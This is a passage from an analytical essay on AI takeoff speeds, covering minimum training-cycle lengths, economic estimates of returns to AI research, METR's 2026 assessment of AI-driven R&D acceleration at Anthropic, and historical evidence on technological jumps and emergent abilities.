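If each round must take at least three months, the last hours of the series stretch into years. A one-day minimum also rules out the infinity, but it delays the millionfold mark by only nine days, and speed still rises a thousandfold every ten days. Ord's theorem is therefore a strong argument against singular growth but a weak one against a hard takeoff, which depends on how long the minimum is and how much improvement each round can bring.

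Li and colleagues also find that a fixed delay removes the infinity. In their version, it takes time to put an improvement to work, and the gains per round can keep growing. With a delay of three months, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, a system that had already improved a hundredfold would reach 10,000 times its starting capability after 6.4 months and 100 million times after 12.8. This is far faster than the growth in the table's three-month column, where each round only doubles the speed.

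More effort cannot fully make up for a long development cycle. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) measures the strength of the feedback in self-improvement with a reproduction number, as epidemiologists do for a disease. When this number is above 1, a small gain in capability brings larger gains in later cycles, even after allowing for research getting harder. With a reproduction number of 2 and a three-month cycle, the effect of such a gain cannot double faster than once every three months, no matter how many researchers or computers are added.

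### Loops of seconds, months and decades

How short the rounds could get depends on what the AI is improving. Ord gives examples that range from seconds to decades.

An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, within seconds. Improving pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, takes months. Replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method manufacturers use to print the most advanced chips, would take decades. If each of these self-improvement loops could produce unlimited gains, the fastest one would determine the speed of progress, and a takeoff within hours would be easy to imagine.

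Ord doubts that the shortest loops could do this. An agent that keeps redesigning its scaffold while the model inside stays the same would probably soon run out of useful changes. The large gains seem to come from the slower loops. AI might shorten those a great deal, but Ord thinks each has some minimum length. This is a judgement about engineering and does not follow from his theorem. If someone found a way for a model to keep improving its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without a long training run each time, the most important rounds could become much shorter.

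If generation time does have a minimum and each round improves capability by a fixed percentage, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through these phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again at a much faster machine pace.
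4. Capability nears a ceiling and levels off.

The super-exponential phase comes before full automation. By the time machines do all the research, earlier and less capable systems may already have shortened the rounds considerably. This is probably the strongest argument for a very short takeoff, because a takeoff measured from full automation would include only the last few rounds. Its length would then depend on how fast the machines work. If superintelligence needed three more doublings, it would take three days at one doubling a day and nine months at one a quarter.

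Growth that never becomes infinite can still be dangerous. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. A three-month lead over a rival company would be equivalent to a lead of two and a half years today. Each new model would also be a larger improvement on the last, and society would have less chance to learn from harm done by moderately powerful systems. But a tenfold speed-up is far short of a hard takeoff, since fitting a decade of progress into 100 hours would take a speed-up of nearly 900 times.

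People could also slow the loop on purpose by moving AI researchers from capabilities to other work, such as safety. Li and colleagues calculate that in their basic model, which has no delay, moving a constant share only postpones the point at which capability becomes infinite. To slow growth to an ordinary exponential, the share would have to rise as the systems improved, reaching 47% at ten times the starting capability and 85% at a thousand times. Whoever ran the loop would therefore have to give up more speed as that speed became more valuable.

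### Ceilings on capability

Any real process of improvement presumably has a ceiling. Near it, the growth equation needs an extra term that is negligible at first and takes over later. For exponential growth, the standard version is

dA/dt = k × A × (1 − A/K)

where K is the ceiling. When A is tiny compared with K, the curve is almost exactly exponential. Growth slows as A approaches K, and the whole curve has the shape of an S. Ord applies the same idea to super-exponential growth. An equation with an infinity in it can therefore describe most of the climb accurately and fail only near the top.

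Such a curve can fit the data for a very long time before it fails. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 three researchers fitted a singular curve to two thousand years of world population, and it predicted an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed without the prediction coming true. Sandberg notes that the population figures stopped following the curve around 1970. He thinks an infinity in a growth model probably means that some other process takes over before that point, and he judges a model more by how well it fits ordinary growth.

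In the four-year series, a ceiling at 100 times the starting speed would stop growth two weeks before the end, before any doubling took less than a week. With a ceiling at a million times the starting speed, growth could continue until about two minutes before the end. A takeoff that speeds up until it takes hours therefore needs both very short rounds and a ceiling far above its starting point.

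Nobody knows where the ceiling on self-improvement is. Ord distinguishes several possibilities, the highest of which is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not win every game from a losing position. Growth might stop at a much lower level if silicon chips or neural networks reach their limits, or if the training data lacks knowledge that people never write down. Burtsev adds that a ceiling may apply only to the current research approach, in which case a new discovery could raise it and restart growth.

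Benthall argues that self-improvement would soon run into such limits, because much of intelligence is prediction. A program can improve its calculations only until they are perfectly accurate and as fast as its hardware allows. It can improve its starting assumptions only by learning from data, and collecting more data means dealing with the outside world. Benthall concludes that a program could not get far just by rewriting itself.

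The argument shows that limits exist, but not how far above human ability they lie. A program that wasted most of its computing power could become many times faster before reaching the limits of its hardware. AI researchers also test different designs for learning systems and keep those that learn best, and an AI could presumably do the same.

### Infinities that depend on the measure

The growth exponent depends on how people measure capability. The blog of Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, used computer chess as evidence against the Singularity. It plotted the programs' Elo ratings, where a player with a 100-point lead has an expected score of 64%. The ratings rose almost linearly over more than 30 years, although the computing power behind them grew exponentially.

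Ord replies that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. Each 100-point increase in rating multiplies those odds by about 1.8. The same progress in chess is therefore linear when measured in Elo points and exponential when measured in odds, and it is not clear which description is better.

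In the growth equation, p can therefore be 0 on one scale and 1 on another, and growth might be super-exponential on only one of them. An infinity depends less on the choice of scale, because if a quantity rises without limit before some date, so does its logarithm. Two researchers who disagree about whether progress is linear or exponential could still agree about whether it becomes infinite in finite time.

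Other changes of scale do remove an infinity. A system that fails on one task in a hundred completes about a hundred tasks per failure, and one that fails on one in a million completes about a million. If the first system stops failing, its number of tasks per failure becomes infinite, though its success rate has only risen from 99% to 100%. Ord compares this with an early description of black holes, which had an infinity at the event horizon that physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates.

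Many recent models avoid the problem of measuring intelligence by letting A stand for efficiency, the amount of AI labour a fixed stock of chips can supply. Ord calls the result a labour explosion. An infinity in such a model would mean an unlimited supply of researchers, not necessarily cleverer ones. Vinge's objection about the fast-thinking dog applies to them unless some of them found a way to build better minds.

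The number of tasks per failure becomes infinite when there are no failures, and METR's time horizon could become infinite in much the same way. A system with an infinite horizon could complete tasks of the kind METR uses, however long, without ever failing. It might still learn slowly or lack originality, and another system might do the same work with far less computing power.

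## What measurements of 2025 and 2026 say about the speed

For decades, people who wrote about the intelligence explosion had to assume a value for the growth exponent. Economists have now tried to estimate it from the history of AI research. In 2026, METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, looking for signs that AI was already speeding up its own development.

### Returns to research

Economists split the growth exponent into two effects. A common version of the equation is

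dA/dt = k × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is software efficiency and R is research effort. The power λ (lambda) allows for crowding. If it is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only 41%. The power β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as efficiency rises.

If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady percentage rates for some years, the equation implies that λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Efficiency has therefore doubled λ/β times for each doubling of total effort. This ratio is the returns to research, r.

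Suppose that AI systems do all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so R rises in proportion to A, and the growth exponent p becomes 1 + λ − β. Both p and r are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, but the same r can give different values of p. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, r is 1.25 and p is 1.2. With λ = 0.25 and β = 0.2, r is still 1.25 but p is only 1.05, so growth accelerates much more slowly.

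Because r compares two growth rates, researchers can estimate it without knowing λ or β. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists the published estimates beside a new one. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how fast efficiency and research effort had grown in several kinds of software. Ege Erdil and colleagues used computer chess, Davidson and Tom Houlden used computer vision, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used both vision and language models. Tadepalli's new estimate compares growth in software efficiency of about 2.5-fold a year with growth in research staff of about 2.4-fold.

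The last column of the table shows how much efficiency would have to rise for progress to become ten times as fast as it was when AI took over the research. The figures follow from the equation if there is no crowding (λ = 1). With crowding, the required rise would be larger.

| Estimate | r | Range | Efficiency gain needed for a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, several fields | none given | 1 to 4 | From 22-fold (r = 4) to unattainable (r = 1) |
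| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | About 130-fold |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | About 70,000-fold |
| Davidson and Houlden, computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | A millionfold |
| Tadepalli, running costs of AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | About 2 million billion-fold |
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Unattainable; progress slows down |

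Four of the six ranges extend below 1, so we can't tell from these data whether progress would accelerate, let alone how sharply. At 1.07 the loop would technically accelerate, but software would almost certainly reach a ceiling long before anyone noticed much of a speedup.

Davidson and Houlden turned their estimate into a forecast in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. They ran a simulation many times, varying three inputs: how much faster software progress became when AI took over the research (2 to 32 times), the starting value of r (0.4 to 3.6), and how far software could improve before reaching its ceiling (the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates). They found about a 60% chance that three or more years of progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that ten or more would. They chose the inputs largely by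 judgement, so the percentages are also largely judgements.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues later calculated that, for values of r between 1.2 and 1.9, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if nothing else got in the way. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Judging by the table, the tenfold increase would be far easier to reach at 1.9 than at 1.2. Davidson and Eth are among the paper's 22 authors, so it is not an independent check on Forethought's work.

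### Why better software alone may not be enough

Most of these estimates treat research effort as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, AI does its tasks with fewer resources, but research still has to wait for people to finish the rest. Improving capability alone spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. A software intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough, and the slower one limits the speed of the explosion.

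Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The method assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. It also assumes that tasks become rarer in a regular pattern as they get longer, so that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. Tadepalli counts only 46% of the horizon's growth, because the rest came from more computing power.

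The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. The 95% intervals are wide, at 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws, which counted as explosions however slowly they accelerated. Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and describe past AI development. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves, and existing sources differ tenfold on that rate. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

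Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how much each improvement in AI helps the people who build the next one. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive for acceleration to sustain itself without more staff or chips. Based on how much engineers say AI helps them, they roughly estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents came out. Over ten points, 15% per point compounds to a fourfold gain in productivity, and 9% to a 2.4-fold gain.

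They conclude that AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration in September 2026. But the 9% has been rising, and they do not rule out it passing the threshold soon. They also point out that the loop could pass the threshold for a while and then weaken, which would produce a spurt of growth but not infinite growth.

### Whether a shortage of chips would slow the loop

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use the same scarce chips as everything else. Tadepalli's model includes the computing power needed to run AI researchers, but not the computing power needed to run their experiments or train new models. Adding these could only make an explosion harder to achieve in that model.

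How much harder depends on whether extra thought can replace experiments. In the formula that Forethought used, research output rises with the square root of thinking speed, so 100 times as much of it gives ten times the output. Now suppose that thought and experiments contribute equally but replace each other poorly:

output = 2 / (1/T + 1/E)

In a simple model where research output depends on the amounts of thought and experiment, all three start at 1. With 100 times as much thought and the same experiments, output rises to 1.98, and even with unlimited thought it never passes 2. A company with millions of tireless AI researchers would then work at most twice as fast as before, until it got more chips for experiments.

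Both formulas are within the range of the evidence. According to Tadepalli, estimates by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu run from no replacement to fairly easy replacement. Chan and colleagues trace the disagreement to whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, chips matter much less. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models, but nobody knows whether this will keep working as the largest models grow. Better researchers might also find better ways to extrapolate.

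Training takes time as well as chips. Chan and colleagues report that the longest training runs can take three months or more, but say there is no direct evidence on how much this would slow progress. They also expect that after 2028 there will be too little internet text to sustain even the current pace, though models now learn much of their mathematics and coding by checking their own attempts.

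### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Economic models of this kind rely mostly on old public data. METR examined current progress inside a leading company and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on METR's estimate from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models themselves.

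The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Measurement or judgement | Rate relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
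| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

Under the main estimate, Anthropic made progress in one year that would have taken about two at the earlier rate. METR has two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Only the first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling.

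METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic's supply of chips was still growing during this period, so this does not show that AI would keep speeding up its own development with a fixed supply.

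Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It said this material could help competitors move faster. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

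Even with complete data, benchmark scores would not have fully measured research ability, because they come from well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can mark. Chan and Huamani (2026), in their Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's view that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

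In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two, Brinsa writes, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

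The company has also tried to measure how much of the research AI leads. It sorted its research and development work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time, and used its own models to rate how automated each one was. By this measure, the share that Claude completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of the research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

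Such a curve can rise quickly while research speeds up much less. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Any further speedup would have to come from the remaining 74%, and the tasks that people still lead may well be the hardest to hand over.

### From a doubled pace to superintelligence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks a doubling is a much bigger change than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backwards from it to the amount of help that researchers must be getting:

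1. Capability depends on software and on training compute. Compute has not been growing faster than before, so software must account for the whole acceleration. Its own rate of progress must have risen by more than a factor of two, perhaps 2.5 to 3.
2. Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on experiments. If the two matter about equally, doubling or tripling software progress takes about four to nine times as much labour.
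3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, keeping up the new pace may take about ten times as much.

The first step is easy to reproduce. If software used to supply half of all progress, doubling the total while compute's contribution stays the same means tripling software progress. If software supplied two thirds, its progress must rise 2.5-fold. Cotra uses "ten times as much labour" to mean researchers who work ten times as fast, not a team ten times larger. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which is consistent with that figure, but people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

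Any error in Cotra's starting figure grows in the later steps. If the doubling is replaced with the 1.4-fold figure for all developers, software progress rises by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8, and the second step gives about three times as much labour. Reaching the tenfold figure would also require speeding up the work that Claude doesn't lead. If Claude still led 26% of the work, people would have to do the rest about 7.4 times as fast.

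In Cotra's simplest extrapolation, better AI speeds up researchers, who then build still better AI sooner, and superintelligence arrives within a year. This forecast depends on the acceleration compounding. METR measured one rise in the pace, which is not enough to tell whether the pace will keep rising.

The technologist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam had argued for nearly the opposite conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published on 27 September 2026. He accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. But he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, and better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly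 underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

Naam saw no signs of acceleration, and wrote more than five weeks before METR published its evidence of one. A doubled pace does not by itself refute him, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still amplify progress that comes from elsewhere. Suppose that people and new chips supply one unit of progress, that this brings half a unit more through better AI, which brings a quarter, and so on. The total is two units. Progress goes twice as fast, but it would fade if the people and chips stopped growing. In general, a loop with a fraction s of the strength it needs eventually multiplies the pace by

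1 / (1 − s)

A loop 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself therefore makes progress only 11% to 25% faster. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, it made progress there about 1.7 times as fast, which implies a loop at roughly 40% of the strength needed. The figures of 9% and 15% from Cunningham and colleagues imply a loop at 60% of that strength, which would eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast. The comparison is rough because the formula gives the pace at which a steady loop would settle, and the real loop is changing. Still, it suggests that Naam's figure is too pessimistic if METR's main estimate is right, though he may still be right that the loop does not yet sustain itself.

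Like Naam, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected less. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's findings and thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

Researchers who build AI are also divided. Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and at several universities. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They agreed that recursive improvement was possible but not on when it might come. The university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers, who see more of the current systems but also have more reason to believe their work is important. The interviews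 took place before the acceleration that METR measured.

### How far the measured speeds are from hours

The table compares these figures with a hard takeoff that fits a decade of AI progress, at the earlier pace, into 100 hours. The decade is an assumption, because no one knows how much progress separates human-level AI from superintelligence.

| Estimate | Pace relative to earlier progress | Time for a decade of earlier progress |
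|---|---|---|
| METR, all developers | 1.4 times | About 7 years |
| METR, Anthropic | 1.9 times | About 5 years |
| Davidson and Houlden, about a 60% chance | At least 3 times over a year | 3 years and 4 months or less |
| Davidson and Houlden, about a 20% chance | At least 10 times over a year | 1 year or less |
| Chan and colleagues, a year and a half after full automation | 10 times | 1 year |
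| Hard takeoff | 876 times | 100 hours |

METR's figures are hundreds of times too low for a hard takeoff, but they describe a company where people still lead most of the research. They are weak evidence about the pace once people are no longer involved. The forecasts by Davidson and Houlden and by Chan and colleagues cover that later stage, and even their fast outcomes take months or years. Neither forecast sets an upper limit on speed, since "ten or more years of progress within one year" would include a takeoff that lasted an afternoon.

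Cotra's one-year extrapolation runs from November 2026 to the arrival of superintelligence, so it includes the time needed to reach human-level AI. A takeoff at the end of that year could last a weekend or six months and still fit her forecast. Tadepalli, and Cunningham and colleagues, ask whether acceleration would sustain itself. Either answer is compatible with a wide range of speeds, although a takeoff of hours would be very hard to explain if the feedback loop were too weak to sustain itself.

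The size of the AI workforce is more direct evidence about the speed. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if AI of that quality needed no more computing power than present systems. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. By the square-root rule, a thousandfold increase in research labour speeds up software progress about 32-fold, so a decade's progress would take a little under four months. An 876-fold speed-up would take about 770,000 times as much labour, so better software or more chips would have to provide a further 770-fold gain. Crowding would increase the labour needed, and a shortage of experiments might make that speed-up impossible.

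The length of a training run is the most direct evidence against a takeoff of hours. A self-improvement loop that needs a new three-month run for each large improvement cannot complete one round in 100 hours. Developers can partly avoid the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, though nobody knows how much they can gain that way. A 22-fold gain in training efficiency would also cut a three-month run to about 100 hours, and a thousandfold gain would cut it to about two, but only for a model as good as the old one. A much better model might need a longer run.

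## Whether there would be any warning

A takeoff lasting months would be far slower than Vinge's 100 hours, but it could still catch people unprepared. How long a change lasts doesn't determine how much warning people get. Past events, both short and long, have come with and without warning.

| | Expected | Unexpected or unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | The first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, which physicists had spent years preparing | The flash crash of May 2010, which was over within about half an hour |
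| Slow | The ageing of Japan's population, visible in birth figures decades ahead | The thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica, under way by the late 1970s but not reported until 1985 |

The physicists at the first atomic bomb test knew the date and bet on the size of the explosion. Almost everyone else first heard of the bomb three weeks later, after Hiroshima. Whether an event comes with warning therefore depends on who is watching. It also depends on what they are ready to believe. Satellites had recorded very low ozone values over Antarctica, for example, but the software flagged them as probable errors, and scientists using an old instrument on the ground reported the loss first.

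A smooth change can also be too fast to cope with. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski safely. The essay discusses a forecast by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. People following the figures would see each step but might not have time to do much about it.

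### Why the start might come as a surprise

Vinge expected a hard takeoff to give the same kind of warning as an avalanche or an earthquake. The causes of both build up in advance, and specialists can often say which slopes and faults are dangerous. They cannot predict the day, because the final trigger may be tiny and resemble many earlier disturbances that did nothing. Vinge suggested that the trigger for a hard takeoff might be "some random, innocent experiment". In his 1993 paper, he imagined researchers protesting that all their previous models were catatonic and that they "were just tweaking some parameters".

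For a small tweak to have such an effect, the system must already be close to a threshold. One reason to expect a threshold is that a machine may need several parts that are of little use separately. An aeroplane with wings and an engine, for example, is of little use without a means of steering. Automating AI research might similarly depend on one last skill, such as choosing which experiments to run. By Amdahl's law, if machines did their share of the research instantly, research would go 10 times as fast when they did 90% of it and 100 times as fast when they did 99%. So even if automation advanced at a steady rate, research would speed up sharply as the last tasks were automated.

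The rise is less steep if the machines work at only 30 times human speed, because even full automation then makes research no more than 30 times as fast. In either case, people would see a large speed-up before machines took over the last tenth of the work. The surprise would be greater if the work machines could do were useless until they gained the last skill.

Another possible cause of a jump is hardware overhang, a stock of computers much larger than a new program needs. Manufacturers keep making more and better chips whether or not anyone knows how to write a human-level AI. If the missing idea comes late, its discoverers can immediately run an enormous number of copies, which the chips available earlier would not have allowed. Slow progress in software would therefore make the eventual jump bigger. Few advanced chips sit idle in 2026, but this doesn't rule out a jump, because a company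 can quickly load a better model onto the chips that ran the old one.

In essays from 2008, Yudkowsky described three more ways for steady causes to produce sudden effects:

- In a cascade, one development opens the way to the next, so that several improvements come in a rush. Yudkowsky guessed that something like this had separated human brains from those of chimpanzees.
- In a cycle, the output of a process becomes its input on the next round, as in a nuclear chain reaction.
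- An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems cheaper to solve, as calculus did in physics. Whoever has it can skip much of the search that earlier progress would lead people to expect.

Yudkowsky's example of a cycle, a nuclear reactor, shows how small a change can cross a threshold. A difference of about a tenth of one percent in the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to determines whether the reaction dies away or grows. At an average of 0.9994, a burst of neutrons halves in about 1,155 rounds of fission, and at 1.0006 it doubles in about the same number of rounds.

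Yet physicists saw that threshold coming. Below it, a reactor multiplies the neutrons from an outside source by 1 / (1 − k), where k is here the number of new neutrons per neutron. A weak self-improvement loop multiplies progress in the same way. The multiple is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99, so it climbs steeply before the threshold. Enrico Fermi's team, which built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, measured the neutrons as the pile grew and predicted which layer of graphite and uranium would take it past the threshold. If AI approached its own threshold gradually, researchers should see a growing speed-up first. But an insight that suddenly strengthened the loop could skip that stage.

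### Christiano's argument that weaker versions come first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that people would have plenty of notice. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody builds the worse version first. AI slightly less capable than an incredibly intelligent system would already transform the economy and the balance of military power, so the world would have been changing rapidly for years before the more capable system arrived.

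Christiano made this testable by predicting that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Likewise, it would double in eight years before it doubled in two. Output has to grow by 19% a year to double in four years and by 100% to double in one. At the recent rate of about 3% a year, doubling takes more than two decades. Christiano called his scenario a slow takeoff only because the slower doublings would come first, and it would still be the fastest global economic growth ever recorded.

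The argument depends on people using the weaker versions widely. A company that kept its best systems for its own research would speed up AI development without adding much to world output. Regulation and construction time could also delay the effect on the economy, and Yudkowsky expected such obstacles to keep AI from greatly affecting economic figures until very late. A weaker version also does not help if it lacks the one part that makes the rest useful. Christiano did not think his argument was conclusive and still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

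No four-year doubling of world output is under way in 2026. If superintelligence arrived by late 2027, as in Cotra's simplest extrapolation, and the economy then doubled within a year, Christiano's prediction would fail. His reasoning would hold up better, because weaker AI did come first and AI companies have used it heavily in their own research. Economic output may be a poor place to look for the warning.

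### Jumps in past technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group extended until 2020, examined how often technologies have jumped ahead of their earlier trends. AI Impacts (2019) collected around ninety suggested cases, many from the public. For each promising case, the researchers looked for a measure with historical data, estimated the earlier rate of progress, and calculated how many years early the jump came.

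Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year. If it now stands at 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in only five years, which is a jump of 95 years. The researchers also judged whether the earlier trend was regular enough for the new point to be a clear break from it.

The researchers examined 38 trends. In 20 of them they found at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and in 15 at least one equal to more than a hundred years. They counted 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of which exceeded a hundred. Only ten events caused a jump that was both larger than a hundred years and a clear break from the trend. Grace (2020), a summary by one of the researchers, adds five events that caused clear but smaller jumps.

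| Case | Measure | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower, 1889 | Height of the tallest structure | About 10,000 years |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which any material superconducts | 140 years |
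| AlexNet, 2012 | Errors in image recognition | None above ten years |
| Chess programs, 1984 to 2018 | Elo rating of the best program | None above ten years |

The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these counts are more of an upper limit than an estimate. A member of the team said in a comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities* that the study gave no evidence about how common jumps are overall.

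How often jumps occur seems to depend a good deal on what is measured. Of the 88 jumps, 73 came in 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships. The six trends that came closest to measuring what a product was for had two jumps, both smaller than a century of progress at the previous rate. An engineer can make one feature extreme by giving up others, but it is harder to make a product suddenly better at its job. This is some evidence against a jump in general intelligence, although six trends are very few.

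AlexNet, a neural network trained on two graphics cards sold for video games, won an image-recognition contest. It is a mild case of software exploiting hardware that people had bought for something else. It changed the direction of AI research, but its improvement in the error rate did not amount to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts had only two earlier years of contest data for that comparison.

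People can sometimes see a jump coming if they look beyond the trend itself. No one could have predicted the Eiffel Tower from a list of the world's tallest structures alone, but Parisians watched it go up for two years. The year before the superconductor of 1987, another new material had produced a jump equal to 26 years of progress at the previous rate, so specialists already knew that something had changed. The size of a jump also depends on the curve that people extrapolate. The records for British warships contain up to eleven jumps if people expect linear or exponential growth, but none if they expect the growth rate itself to keep rising.

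### The dispute over emergent abilities

Language models once seemed to be direct evidence of sudden jumps. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which collected dozens of tasks that small models failed and large ones could do. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. On one set of arithmetic problems, scores for versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 stayed close to zero until the models reached about 13 billion parameters, then rose sharply.

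A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring had created many of the jumps. If an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time will score 0.1%. At 80% per digit it will score 11%, at 90% it will score 35%, and at 99% it will score 90%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the apparent jumps occurred with two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for a near miss.

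Later work still found some evidence of emergence. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks was no better than guessing until a model's general accuracy at predicting text passed a certain point, even when the scoring gave partial credit. The same year Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that training small models specifically on a task could reveal a coming jump in performance. In the best cases, the researchers could predict the jump from models trained with a quarter of the computing power at which it occurred. If developers quadrupled their computing power every year, that would give a year's notice.

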